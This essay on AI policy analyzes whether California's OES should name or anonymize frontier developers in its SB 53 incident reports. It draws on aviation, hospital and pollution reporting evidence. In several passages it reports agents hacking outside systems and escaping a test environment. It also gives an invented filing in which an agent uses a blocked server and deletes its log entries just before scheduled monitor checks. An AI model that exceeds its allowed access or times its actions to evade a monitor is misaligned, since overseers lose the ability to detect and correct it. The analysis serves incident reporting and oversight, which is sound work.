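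Developers may tell the state more if the public can't trace the information back to them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), written partly at Google DeepMind, gives several reasons they might withhold information. Reporting an incident could damage a company's reputation, expose it to lawsuits or reveal commercially sensitive information to competitors. A legal duty to disclose safety test results might discourage some companies from testing rigorously. Companies may also be reluctant to admit failures unless they know their competitors will do the same.

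Kolt and colleagues suggest removing the developer's name from damaging information before sharing it with other developers and outside experts, but giving trustworthy government agencies the named version. They warn that readers may still be able to identify the developer from the tests it ran.

Another argument is that the details of an incident could help attackers. If OES explained how someone had copied a model's weights, a thief could try the same method on a company that hadn't fixed the flaw.

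Naming firms could also be unfair to those that look hardest for problems. Suppose Firms A and B each have ten reportable incidents a year, but A notices eight and B notices two. In a table with names, A would look four times as dangerous as B, when the real difference is that A monitors its models more closely. If customers then moved from A to B, neither firm would have much reason to improve its monitoring.

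### The case for naming

People who never chose to use a frontier model could still die or lose property if it fails, which gives them a claim to know whose model it was. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a related point in October when he said that knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, even though governments and businesses also depend on those models, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). But he proposed that countries agree on incident categories and exchange information securely, which they could do without publishing names.

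Names would also let buyers and investors respond. California (2025) declared in SB 53's findings that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. An anonymous table probably wouldn't help competition much, because a hospital choosing between two AI systems can't use the news that one of six developers had an incident. Publicity may also be one of the few penalties available. Fischer and Presta point out that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents hack other systems, because federal hacking law requires proof of intentional access.

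Finally, names would help outsiders check whether the state had done its job. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Suppose OES reports two loss-of-control incidents, and a journalist knows that Firm A's model injured someone. Without names, the journalist can't tell whether OES counted that injury. If the report named Firms B and C, the journalist could ask why Firm A was missing.

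Two of the main policy proposals rely on checks by people who would already know the filer's name. In a Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues describe SB 53's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies manage their own risks and government bodies verify what they say. GovAI recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and follow-up to make sure developers fix what went wrong. Either approach could work without revealing the filer to the public, but the public would then have to trust the verifiers.

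### What can candor affect when filing is compulsory?

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, so a company that obeys the law will file whether or not its identity is protected. But it still has some discretion over how hard to look for incidents, which ones qualify and how much detail to give.

In borderline cases, a company has to judge whether a deception incident demonstrates a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. If publicity would be expensive, it has a reason to decide that the increase wasn't material. The penalty for getting this wrong is at most $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. If a company thought there was a 30% chance that the state would find out, the expected penalty would be at most $300,000 per violation.

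Companies also exploit vague rules when they have other reasons not to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a review of reporting systems in nine US industries, describes car manufacturers that denied during federal investigations that certain defects were related to safety. One of them later recalled vehicles for the same defects. A clearer definition of a reportable incident would probably reduce this problem more than anonymity would.

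Lawyers will be careful about how much detail they put in a company's "short and plain statement", because OES can pass the filing to the Attorney General and a court might order the company to produce its own copy. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected reports from legal discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. Leaving a company's name out of the annual report doesn't protect its filing from discovery. GovAI proposes testing safe harbors, which would reduce the legal consequences for companies that report early and candidly. These could work whether or not the public knew who had reported.

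The 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and a developer that doesn't look for deception by its models may never discover any. Suppose better monitoring costs $1 million a year and has a 20% chance each year of finding a deception incident the developer would otherwise have missed. If fixing the flaw early saves $10 million, the expected saving is $2 million a year, so the monitoring is worthwhile.

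Now suppose OES names the company, and the publicity costs it P million dollars. The monitoring is worthwhile only if:

0.2 × (10 − P) > 1, or P < 5

Publicity that costs more than $5 million would therefore discourage the company from monitoring. But if the incident had a 90% chance of becoming public under the company's name anyway, finding it would add only a tenth of the publicity cost, so publicity would have to cost more than $50 million to discourage monitoring. Naming should therefore discourage detection mainly when an incident would otherwise stay secret. Of the four kinds of incident in SB 53, this applies mostly to deception.

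Unreliable anonymity would help only partly. If readers had a 43% chance of tracing the deception incident to the company, the company would buy the monitoring only if it expected publicity to cost less than about $12 million. A company that expected publicity to cost $20 million would still not buy it.

### What does anonymity protect when firms publish incidents themselves?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published many incidents under their own names, so anonymity in the OES report can't keep those secret. It can still help a company control when and how it discloses incidents. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the notice to a general public email inbox. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only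 when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

An annual report wouldn't have sped up either disclosure. But if OES named filers, a company would know that the public would eventually learn about any reportable incident, so it would gain less by keeping quiet until then.

Anonymity also benefits the least candid companies most, which is odd if its purpose is to encourage candor. A company that has publicized none of its incidents may keep them secret indefinitely, while one that has publicized them all gains almost nothing. The open company is also more likely to be blamed for another company's incident.

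### What happened when Denmark exposed and then protected reports?

Denmark's aviation regulator received about half as many safety reports in 1998 as in 1996, after freedom of information law forced it to release the contents of reports in 1997 (Christensen, 2007). Christensen, a director at the regulator, says in the presentation *Learning from Incidents* that aircraft operators complained and accident investigators stopped giving the regulator supplementary information.

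This is a before-and-after comparison in one country, and something else might have contributed to the fall. But Denmark had not yet introduced immunity for people who reported, so a change in immunity can't explain the fall. That makes it better evidence about exposure than the more famous reform that followed.

In August 2001 Denmark made it illegal not to report an aviation safety occurrence, made it illegal for the authorities to disclose reports, and barred the state from prosecuting people on the basis of what they had reported. According to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), the number of flight reports rose by more than 75%. The regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002, about 24% of them in a new category for air traffic control, where it had previously received few.

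These figures don't show how much confidentiality contributed, because the duty to report and the immunity began at the same time. Immunity may have mattered more than confidentiality to air traffic controllers. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article on an aviation safety website, explains that before the reform, controllers did not report aircraft flying too close together because they feared sanctions.

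The Danish experience transfers to SB 53 only in part. It mostly concerned individuals, such as pilots and controllers, who might lose their licenses, while SB 53 requires reports from companies. The reports that dried up after 1997 were also voluntary. And Denmark had exposed the contents of individual reports, which California would keep confidential even if OES named the filers in its annual report. The closest parallel under SB 53 is the voluntary report, such as one about a model below the computing threshold. A company that expected to be named might not file one.

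Confidentiality doesn't guarantee participation either. Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined a confidential reporting program modeled on NASA's aviation system. They also found little research on anonymity for companies that are required to report, which is the question California faces. In the industries they reviewed, most mandatory systems were open or confidential, so the agency at least knew who had filed.

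### What happens when the public can see names?

Research on hospitals suggests that publishing names can change behavior more than private feedback does. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (2003), by Judith Hibbard and colleagues, studied a public report on 24 hospitals in Wisconsin. Other hospitals in the state were randomly assigned to receive a private report on their own performance or no report. Hospitals in the public report made more effort to improve in the areas where they had scored badly. But they were not chosen at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

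Publicly naming hospitals can also make them behave worse. *Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove and colleagues, studied New York and Pennsylvania, which published the death rates of heart surgery patients by hospital and surgeon. Providers responded partly by choosing healthier patients, and outcomes for sicker patients got worse. An AI developer could similarly improve its record by monitoring less or classifying fewer incidents as reportable.

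Investors have reacted to public reports of industrial pollution. Since the late 1980s, US factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals in a public inventory. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (1997), by Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

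Some of those cuts may not have happened. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the inventory with government air monitors and found that large reported reductions didn't always match the monitor readings. OES would have no similar way to independently measure deception inside a company.

Data breaches are a closer comparison, because companies report failures of their own systems. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%. Some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had taken the encryption key too. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by about 13%. The study supports mandatory reporting and clear definitions, but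 it doesn't isolate the effect of publishing names.

The biggest obstacle to applying any of this to SB 53 is that the numbers are so small. A hospital's death rate can reflect hundreds of operations, but a developer's annual count will usually be zero, one or two. Suppose two equally safe developers each average 0.5 incidents a year, following independent Poisson distributions. One would still have more incidents than the other in 53% of years. Buyers who relied on the annual ranking would often punish a developer for bad luck.

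A named account of a single incident doesn't have this problem, because buyers can judge what went wrong and how the company responded. Named accounts could also correct the unfairness to firms that search hardest for incidents. In an anonymous table, OES couldn't credit A with finding its own incidents within a day while B learned of its incidents from victims. If OES reported this by name, A's larger number would look much less alarming.

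On this evidence, anonymity is easiest to defend for voluntary reports and for deception that hurt nobody. It is hardest to defend when a model has killed or injured someone, because the company is less likely to keep the incident secret and the public has a stronger claim to know.

### Can OES hide the details without hiding the firm?

OES could publish either the firm's name or the technical details of an incident without publishing the other. The examples below are invented.

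| | Leaves out the method | Explains the method |
|---|---|---|
| Names the firm | "Thieves copied Firm A's model weights." | "Thieves copied Firm A's model weights through an unsecured backup server." |
| Doesn't name the firm | "Thieves copied a developer's model weights." | "Thieves copied a developer's model weights through an unsecured backup server." |

Buyers and investors need the filer's name, while other developers need the method so they can check their own backup servers. Attackers would learn most from the method, so the worry about helping them is mainly a reason to withhold technical details. SB 53 already tells OES to leave out anything that would compromise cybersecurity, public safety or trade secrets, and those exclusions would still apply if the Legislature removed the word "anonymized".

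Naming a firm before it has fixed the flaw could invite another attack. OES could address that risk by withholding the name until then, which would be a much narrower protection than permanent anonymity.

Other developers can receive technical details without those details being made public. Kolt and colleagues propose giving different recipients different information. For example, an incident report for other developers would describe the hazardous use of a model but not the model's architecture or training data. Some companies already have a private channel. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, although it is unclear how they use the agreement. Start-ups outside the group and independent researchers might hear nothing.

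Withholding a firm's name protects its identity less reliably if OES explains the method, because a single detail can identify the firm. An agency that wants to protect the firm therefore tends to remove technical details too, even those that would be safe to publish if the firm were named.

### What does early warning lose when OES merges categories?

Merging kinds of incident makes it harder to notice that one kind is becoming more common. Suppose developers report an average of four incidents a year, of which 0.5 involve deception. A new generation of models then raises the average for deception to three, while the other kinds stay the same. Assume again that the counts follow Poisson distributions.

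If OES publishes deception cases separately, readers could treat three or more in a year as a warning. Only 1.4% of normal years would reach that threshold, but 58% of years would after a sixfold rise in deception. If OES publishes only the total, readers would need a threshold of nine or more incidents to keep false alarms about as rare, at 2% of normal years. The same rise in deception would then trigger the warning in only 21% of years.

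Printing a band would hide the rise about as well. If OES printed "0 to 4" for small numbers of deception incidents, the entry would change in only 18% of years after the rise. Combining several years would also delay the warning. Even an annual report is slow, since an incident that OES reviews in February wouldn't appear until the following January.

OES would still have the full filings, so the state could notice a trend that the public couldn't. In Denmark, for example, the aviation regulator analyzed confidential reports and found, according to Christensen, that runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be, were mainly a problem for leisure pilots at one airport with a complicated layout. It ran a safety campaign, and incursions by private aircraft fell from 52 in 2003 to nine in 2006. But the regulator received about 3,700 reports a year and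 understood aviation well. OES will have very few reports about a technology that is still changing quickly, so it may need outside researchers to recognize what the reports have in common.

Those researchers would need more than the four legal categories. Hoefer argues that a collection of incident reports can show which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failures and whether certain behaviors occur together. OES could publish every category separately and still reveal none of this, because two deception incidents might have the same cause or nothing in common.

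Most warning signs may never reach OES. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. SB 53 covers harmless incidents only if they involve deception. Adding near misses, as GovAI recommends, would give OES more to learn from, but it would also strengthen the case for confidentiality. Wei and Heim report a consensus among researchers that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

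The Hugging Face break-in shows how useful a description can be. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the break-in became public, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. They could learn from the account that a model might escape a test environment and attack a real company. They could check their own tests without knowing that the model was OpenAI's, but a table listing only "one incident" would not have shown them what to check.

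## What could a safe and useful annual report contain?

The number of incidents will probably be the least useful part of OES's annual report. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and CalMatters suggested that the report might clarify how far models can attack infrastructure or act without human direction. Readers couldn't learn either of those things from a total of two incidents. But OES could also publish lessons from incidents and facts about its own work, and it could give legislators more information than it gives the public.

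The three invented years below use the six firms from the earlier example, in which A files most often and F least. OES reviews every report in the year it arrives and counts no reports from the public. It can print exact counts or fixed bands of five, starting with 0 to 4.

| Invented year | What developers filed | Exact version | Banded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty year | Nothing | 0 incidents | 0 to 4 |
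| Two-filing year | Two deception incidents, both from Firm C | 2 incidents | 0 to 4 |
| Twelve-filing year | Twelve incidents from A, B, C and D | 12 incidents: 8 deception, 4 with actual harm | 10 to 14 |

### A year with no filings

An exact zero tells outsiders and rival firms the same thing, that nobody filed. The band doesn't tell them even that. Either way, a legislator's next question is whether there was nothing to report or whether companies failed to report it. OES could help by adding facts about its own work:

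- how many reports the public sent in, and how many of them OES reviewed
- whether every large developer sent its summaries of internal-use risk on schedule
- whether OES has accepted a federal reporting rule as a substitute for California's
- whether OES met its own deadline for reviewing developers' reports

The summaries are a useful check on compliance because large developers must file them even in a year with no incidents. If they all arrive on time, companies are at least using the portal.

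Some figures about OES's work would defeat the purpose of the band. An average review time of 41 days or a backlog of one report would show that a developer had filed something. OES could instead state that it reviewed every developer's report within 60 days, which would be true even if there were none. But if OES missed that deadline one year and dropped the sentence, readers would guess that a developer had filed a report.

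Legislators will also ask why well-known break-ins didn't count. OES could explain each exclusion in a year with no incidents to report, but if it did so every year, readers could infer that any well-known break-in missing from the list had counted. Publishing general guidance on when a break-in that harmed nobody counts would be safer.

### Two filings from one firm

Suppose C filed both reports and OES prints the total of two. An outsider will calculate a 67% chance that A filed at least one of them and only a 27% chance that C did. Firm A knows it filed nothing, so it puts the chance at 75% for B and 44% for C. Firm B puts it at 84% for A. The outsider, A and B each think the most likely filer is a firm that filed nothing, but C learns that none of its rivals filed. If OES prints the band instead, C learns only that its rivals filed at most two reports between them, and outsiders learn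 almost nothing.

A legislator would want to know that both reports came from one firm, since that suggests a problem at one company rather than across the industry. Under the same assumptions, publishing this fact would lower an outsider's estimate for C to 7%, because A is much more likely than C to have two incidents in a year. Relying on that drop would be risky, because a single news story about C could reverse it.

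The band gives legislators almost nothing to act on, so they would need to read the filings, and they would want to know whether C had fixed the problem. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. A confidential note that C had refused to fix a flaw would be better evidence for giving OES that power than any public count.

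### Twelve filings from four firms

Suppose developer A filed six reports, B three, C two and D one. The eight deception incidents came from A, B and C. A and B also had three loss-of-control incidents between them, and D had the only weight theft.

A table with all four legal categories would leave D as the only contributor to one cell. If OES merges the three categories that require actual harm, the merged cell has four incidents from A, B and D, and both published cells have three contributors. Firm B can subtract its own reports and learn that other firms filed six deception incidents and three with actual harm, but neither B nor any other firm working alone can work out another firm's share.

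The report would not hide that A had filed. An outsider would be more than 99% sure of that, 98% sure that B had filed, 84% sure about C and 59% sure about D. The outsider would also see a 41% chance that E had filed and a 29% chance that F had, though neither did. The band would barely lower these numbers. OES can still keep confidential how many reports each firm filed and which incidents were whose.

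The exact version is the first of these reports that gives a legislator useful statistics. It shows that two-thirds of the incidents involved deception and that four did actual harm, a breakdown that the banded version omits. Those figures might justify a hearing on how developers monitor their models.

### Lessons that don't need a table

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. NASA's *ASRS* describes this failure as one of the reasons for creating the agency's aviation reporting system.

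TWA's pilots needed to know about the trap within six weeks, but they didn't need to know which airline had found it. An annual report would have been too late. OES could send developers short alerts during the year and collect them in the annual report. OES says its cybersecurity center, which hosts the incident portal, already offers California's public bodies free membership in a network for sharing information about cyber threats. The center would need a similar channel to reach developers.

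Alerts could also reduce the need for the annual report to teach safety lessons. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely succeed at both teaching safety lessons and holding companies accountable, because the two goals often require opposite designs. OES could use alerts mainly for lessons, and use the annual report and the filings it sends to legislators mainly for accountability.

An alert might reveal that someone had filed a report, so OES should also base alerts on public incidents and published research, and issue some even in years without filings. OES would have far less material to combine than NASA does. According to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, NASA has released over 6,000 alerts from more than 1.4 million reports, about one for every 230. OES will often have to base an alert on a single incident, and the source of such an alert is the hardest to disguise.

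### Disguising one incident

NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for railroads, and NASA's *Confidentiality* shows a sample report before and after editing. The original gives the train's number, its route and its speed, which was 32 mph where the limit was 30. The edited version replaces all of these with letters but notes that the train was 2 mph over the limit. The editors removed the numbers that could identify the train and kept the amount by which it was speeding, which is what matters for safety.

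OES could edit a developer's statement in the same way. Here is an invented filing from Firm D:

> From March 14 to 18, an agent running on our Heron 3 model was laying out a chip at our Austin office. Our monitor reads the agent's activity log every six hours. The agent repeatedly used a server we had blocked, then deleted the entries about 20 minutes before each check. An engineer noticed the gaps on April 2. We have moved the log to a machine the agent can't reach.

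A generalized version might read:

> An AI agent doing engineering work for its developer repeatedly used a server the developer had blocked. It deleted the evidence from its activity log shortly before each scheduled check. An employee later noticed the gaps, and the developer moved the log out of the agent's reach.

The edited account has no names, dates or places. It says "engineering work" instead of mentioning the chip, which would have identified D if no other firm designed its own chips. It says "shortly before" to keep the important part of the timing, which is that the agent anticipated the checks.

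The words "scheduled check" could still reveal D's identity. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Suppose D's framework describes periodic log checks, while the other five firms' frameworks describe continuous monitoring. Anyone who compared the six documents could then identify D in an afternoon.

This is also the detail that other developers need most, because it shows that a model can learn a monitor's schedule and work around it. OES could report only that the agent deleted evidence from its log, and recommend continuous monitoring in a separate alert based on published research. That would hide D better, but readers wouldn't know that a model had already worked around a monitor's schedule.

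### Consent, delay and restricted access

OES could ask firms for permission to name them. For example, its reporting form could have a box that a firm checks to let OES confirm the filing once the incident is public under the firm's name. A firm that had been open about an incident would then also get credit for reporting it.

As with other waivers, one firm's consent affects the other firms. In the two-filing year, C's consent would clear all five of them. In the twelve-filing year, if A let OES attribute six incidents to it, the chance that D had filed would fall slightly, from 59% to 55%, because A had filed more than its usual share. If A had filed only one incident, the others would have come under more suspicion.

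Delaying publication does more to reduce the harm of a developer being identified than to reduce the chance of it. After two years the developer has probably fixed the flaw, but lawsuits and news stories have given readers more details to match against the report. OES could count an incident on time and describe it in a later report. It could also keep an incident out of this year's count by leaving the review unfinished, since SB 53 sets no deadline for reviews. That would be bad practice, because legislators couldn't tell whether OES had delayed the review to protect the developer's identity or had neglected it.

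The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* that an agency can include more detail when it releases data to a defined group and controls who sees it. A public release is almost impossible to take back.

Legislators are the easiest group to include, because OES may already send them filings. A confidential annex to the annual report would be riskier, because the public records exemption doesn't mention summaries that OES writes. Records requests to the Legislature also fall under a separate law.

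Sharing records with outside researchers is harder still. They aren't on SB 53's list of recipients, and showing an exempt record to one member of the public can waive the exemption for everyone. The law also requires OES to limit access to reports about internal use to "personnel with a specific need to know", according to the text on Counsel Stack. OES could avoid much of this difficulty by hiring researchers. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works at OES.

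Two recently signed California laws may supply other candidates. According to the Governor of California, SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. OES would have to check whether those auditors also work for developers, since an auditor could combine what it knows about its clients with what OES shows it.

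### Checks before release

OES should start by counting the distinct firms behind every figure in the draft and every figure a reader could obtain by subtraction, with affiliates counted as one firm. In the twelve-filing year, the draft passes a three-firm minimum, but disclosing that one incident involved stolen weights would single out D.

Next, someone should try to work out from the draft which developers filed the reports. The ICO recommends a "motivated intruder" test, which is based on a reasonably competent person who searches the internet, press archives and other agencies' anonymized releases, uses AI tools, and asks people who might know. The guidance is about identifying people, but its list of possible intruders includes investigative journalists and industrial spies, who might also be interested in OES's report.

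OES could hire testers who haven't seen the filings and ask them how likely each firm is to have filed, before and after they read the draft. The change in their answers would show how much the draft revealed. OES should also revise the draft if the testers become confident about the wrong firm. An AI developer can lose customers over a guess, so OES needs a stricter standard here than the ICO, which doesn't treat an educated guess as identification even when the guess is right.

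The testers should work every year, including years when OES receives no filings. If OES hired them only when it had filings to protect, the contract would be a clue that filings existed.

OES should then repeat the calculations from each covered firm's position, subtracting that firm's own reports and seeing what remains. With six firms, this takes six runs, plus a few for firms that share a lawyer or auditor. Firms that filed nothing need a run too, because knowing that it had filed nothing raised A's estimate for C from 27% to 44%.

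Finally, OES would check the report against everything already public, including its earlier reports, its alerts and other states' figures. The ICO gives the example of a public authority that released yearly statistics about the participants in a program for three years, then refused in the fourth because there were fewer participants, a high-profile event had made people more curious about them, and the media had published more about the program. OES can't easily do the same, because refusing after three years of published zeros would suggest that somebody had filed. The format therefore has to be cautious enough for a bad year from the start.

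### Should OES publish its disclosure rule?

If OES published its rule before the year began, developers and legislators would know how much protection to expect. OES would also find it harder to choose a vaguer format in a year when the figures embarrassed a company or OES itself.

Announcing any contributor minimum is risky because readers can use it to infer more than the report states. If OES splits the total by kind only when at least three firms contributed to each part, publishing the split in the twelve-filing year reveals that at least three firms reported deception and at least three reported actual harm.

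A fixed band doesn't have this problem, because OES sets its limits before anyone files. OES could therefore safely publish the bands, the list of checks and the kinds of reader it tests against. It should keep the testers' findings confidential, because they would show readers how to identify the filer.

### What the wording of SB 53 allows

Section 22757.13 leaves OES fairly free to choose the report's format. It mainly requires that the report come out every year and that its information about incidents be both "anonymized" and "aggregated".

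| Option | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact counts | Allowed on the weak reading, doubtful on the strong one | A small total can point to a firm |
| Fixed bands | Apparently allowed | The law doesn't require exact figures |
| Lessons combined from several incidents | Apparently allowed | They are aggregated, if the details don't identify a firm |
| Figures about OES's own work | Apparently allowed | Nothing limits the report to incidents |
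| A published disclosure rule | Apparently allowed | The law neither requires nor forbids one |
| Filings sent to legislators | Allowed | OES must first strongly consider the risks |
| More detail about an incident in a later report | Doubtful | The law ties each report to recently reviewed incidents |
| A written account of one incident | Doubtful | One incident is hard to call "aggregated" |
| Alerts during the year | Doubtful | The law doesn't mention them |
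| Naming a firm with its consent | Doubtful | "Anonymized" has no exception for consent |
| A confidential annex for legislators | Doubtful | The records exemption may not cover it |
| Filings shown to outside researchers | Needs amendment | They aren't among the listed recipients |
| Naming a firm without its consent | Needs amendment | The information must be anonymized |
| Incident figures only every few years | Needs amendment | The duty is annual |

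A bill to expand incident reporting, as the Governor recommended in November, could settle most of the doubtful cases in a few sentences. It could let OES describe single incidents, issue alerts and name firms that consent in writing. To give researchers access, the bill would also have to state that sharing a filing under a confidentiality agreement doesn't waive the records exemption.
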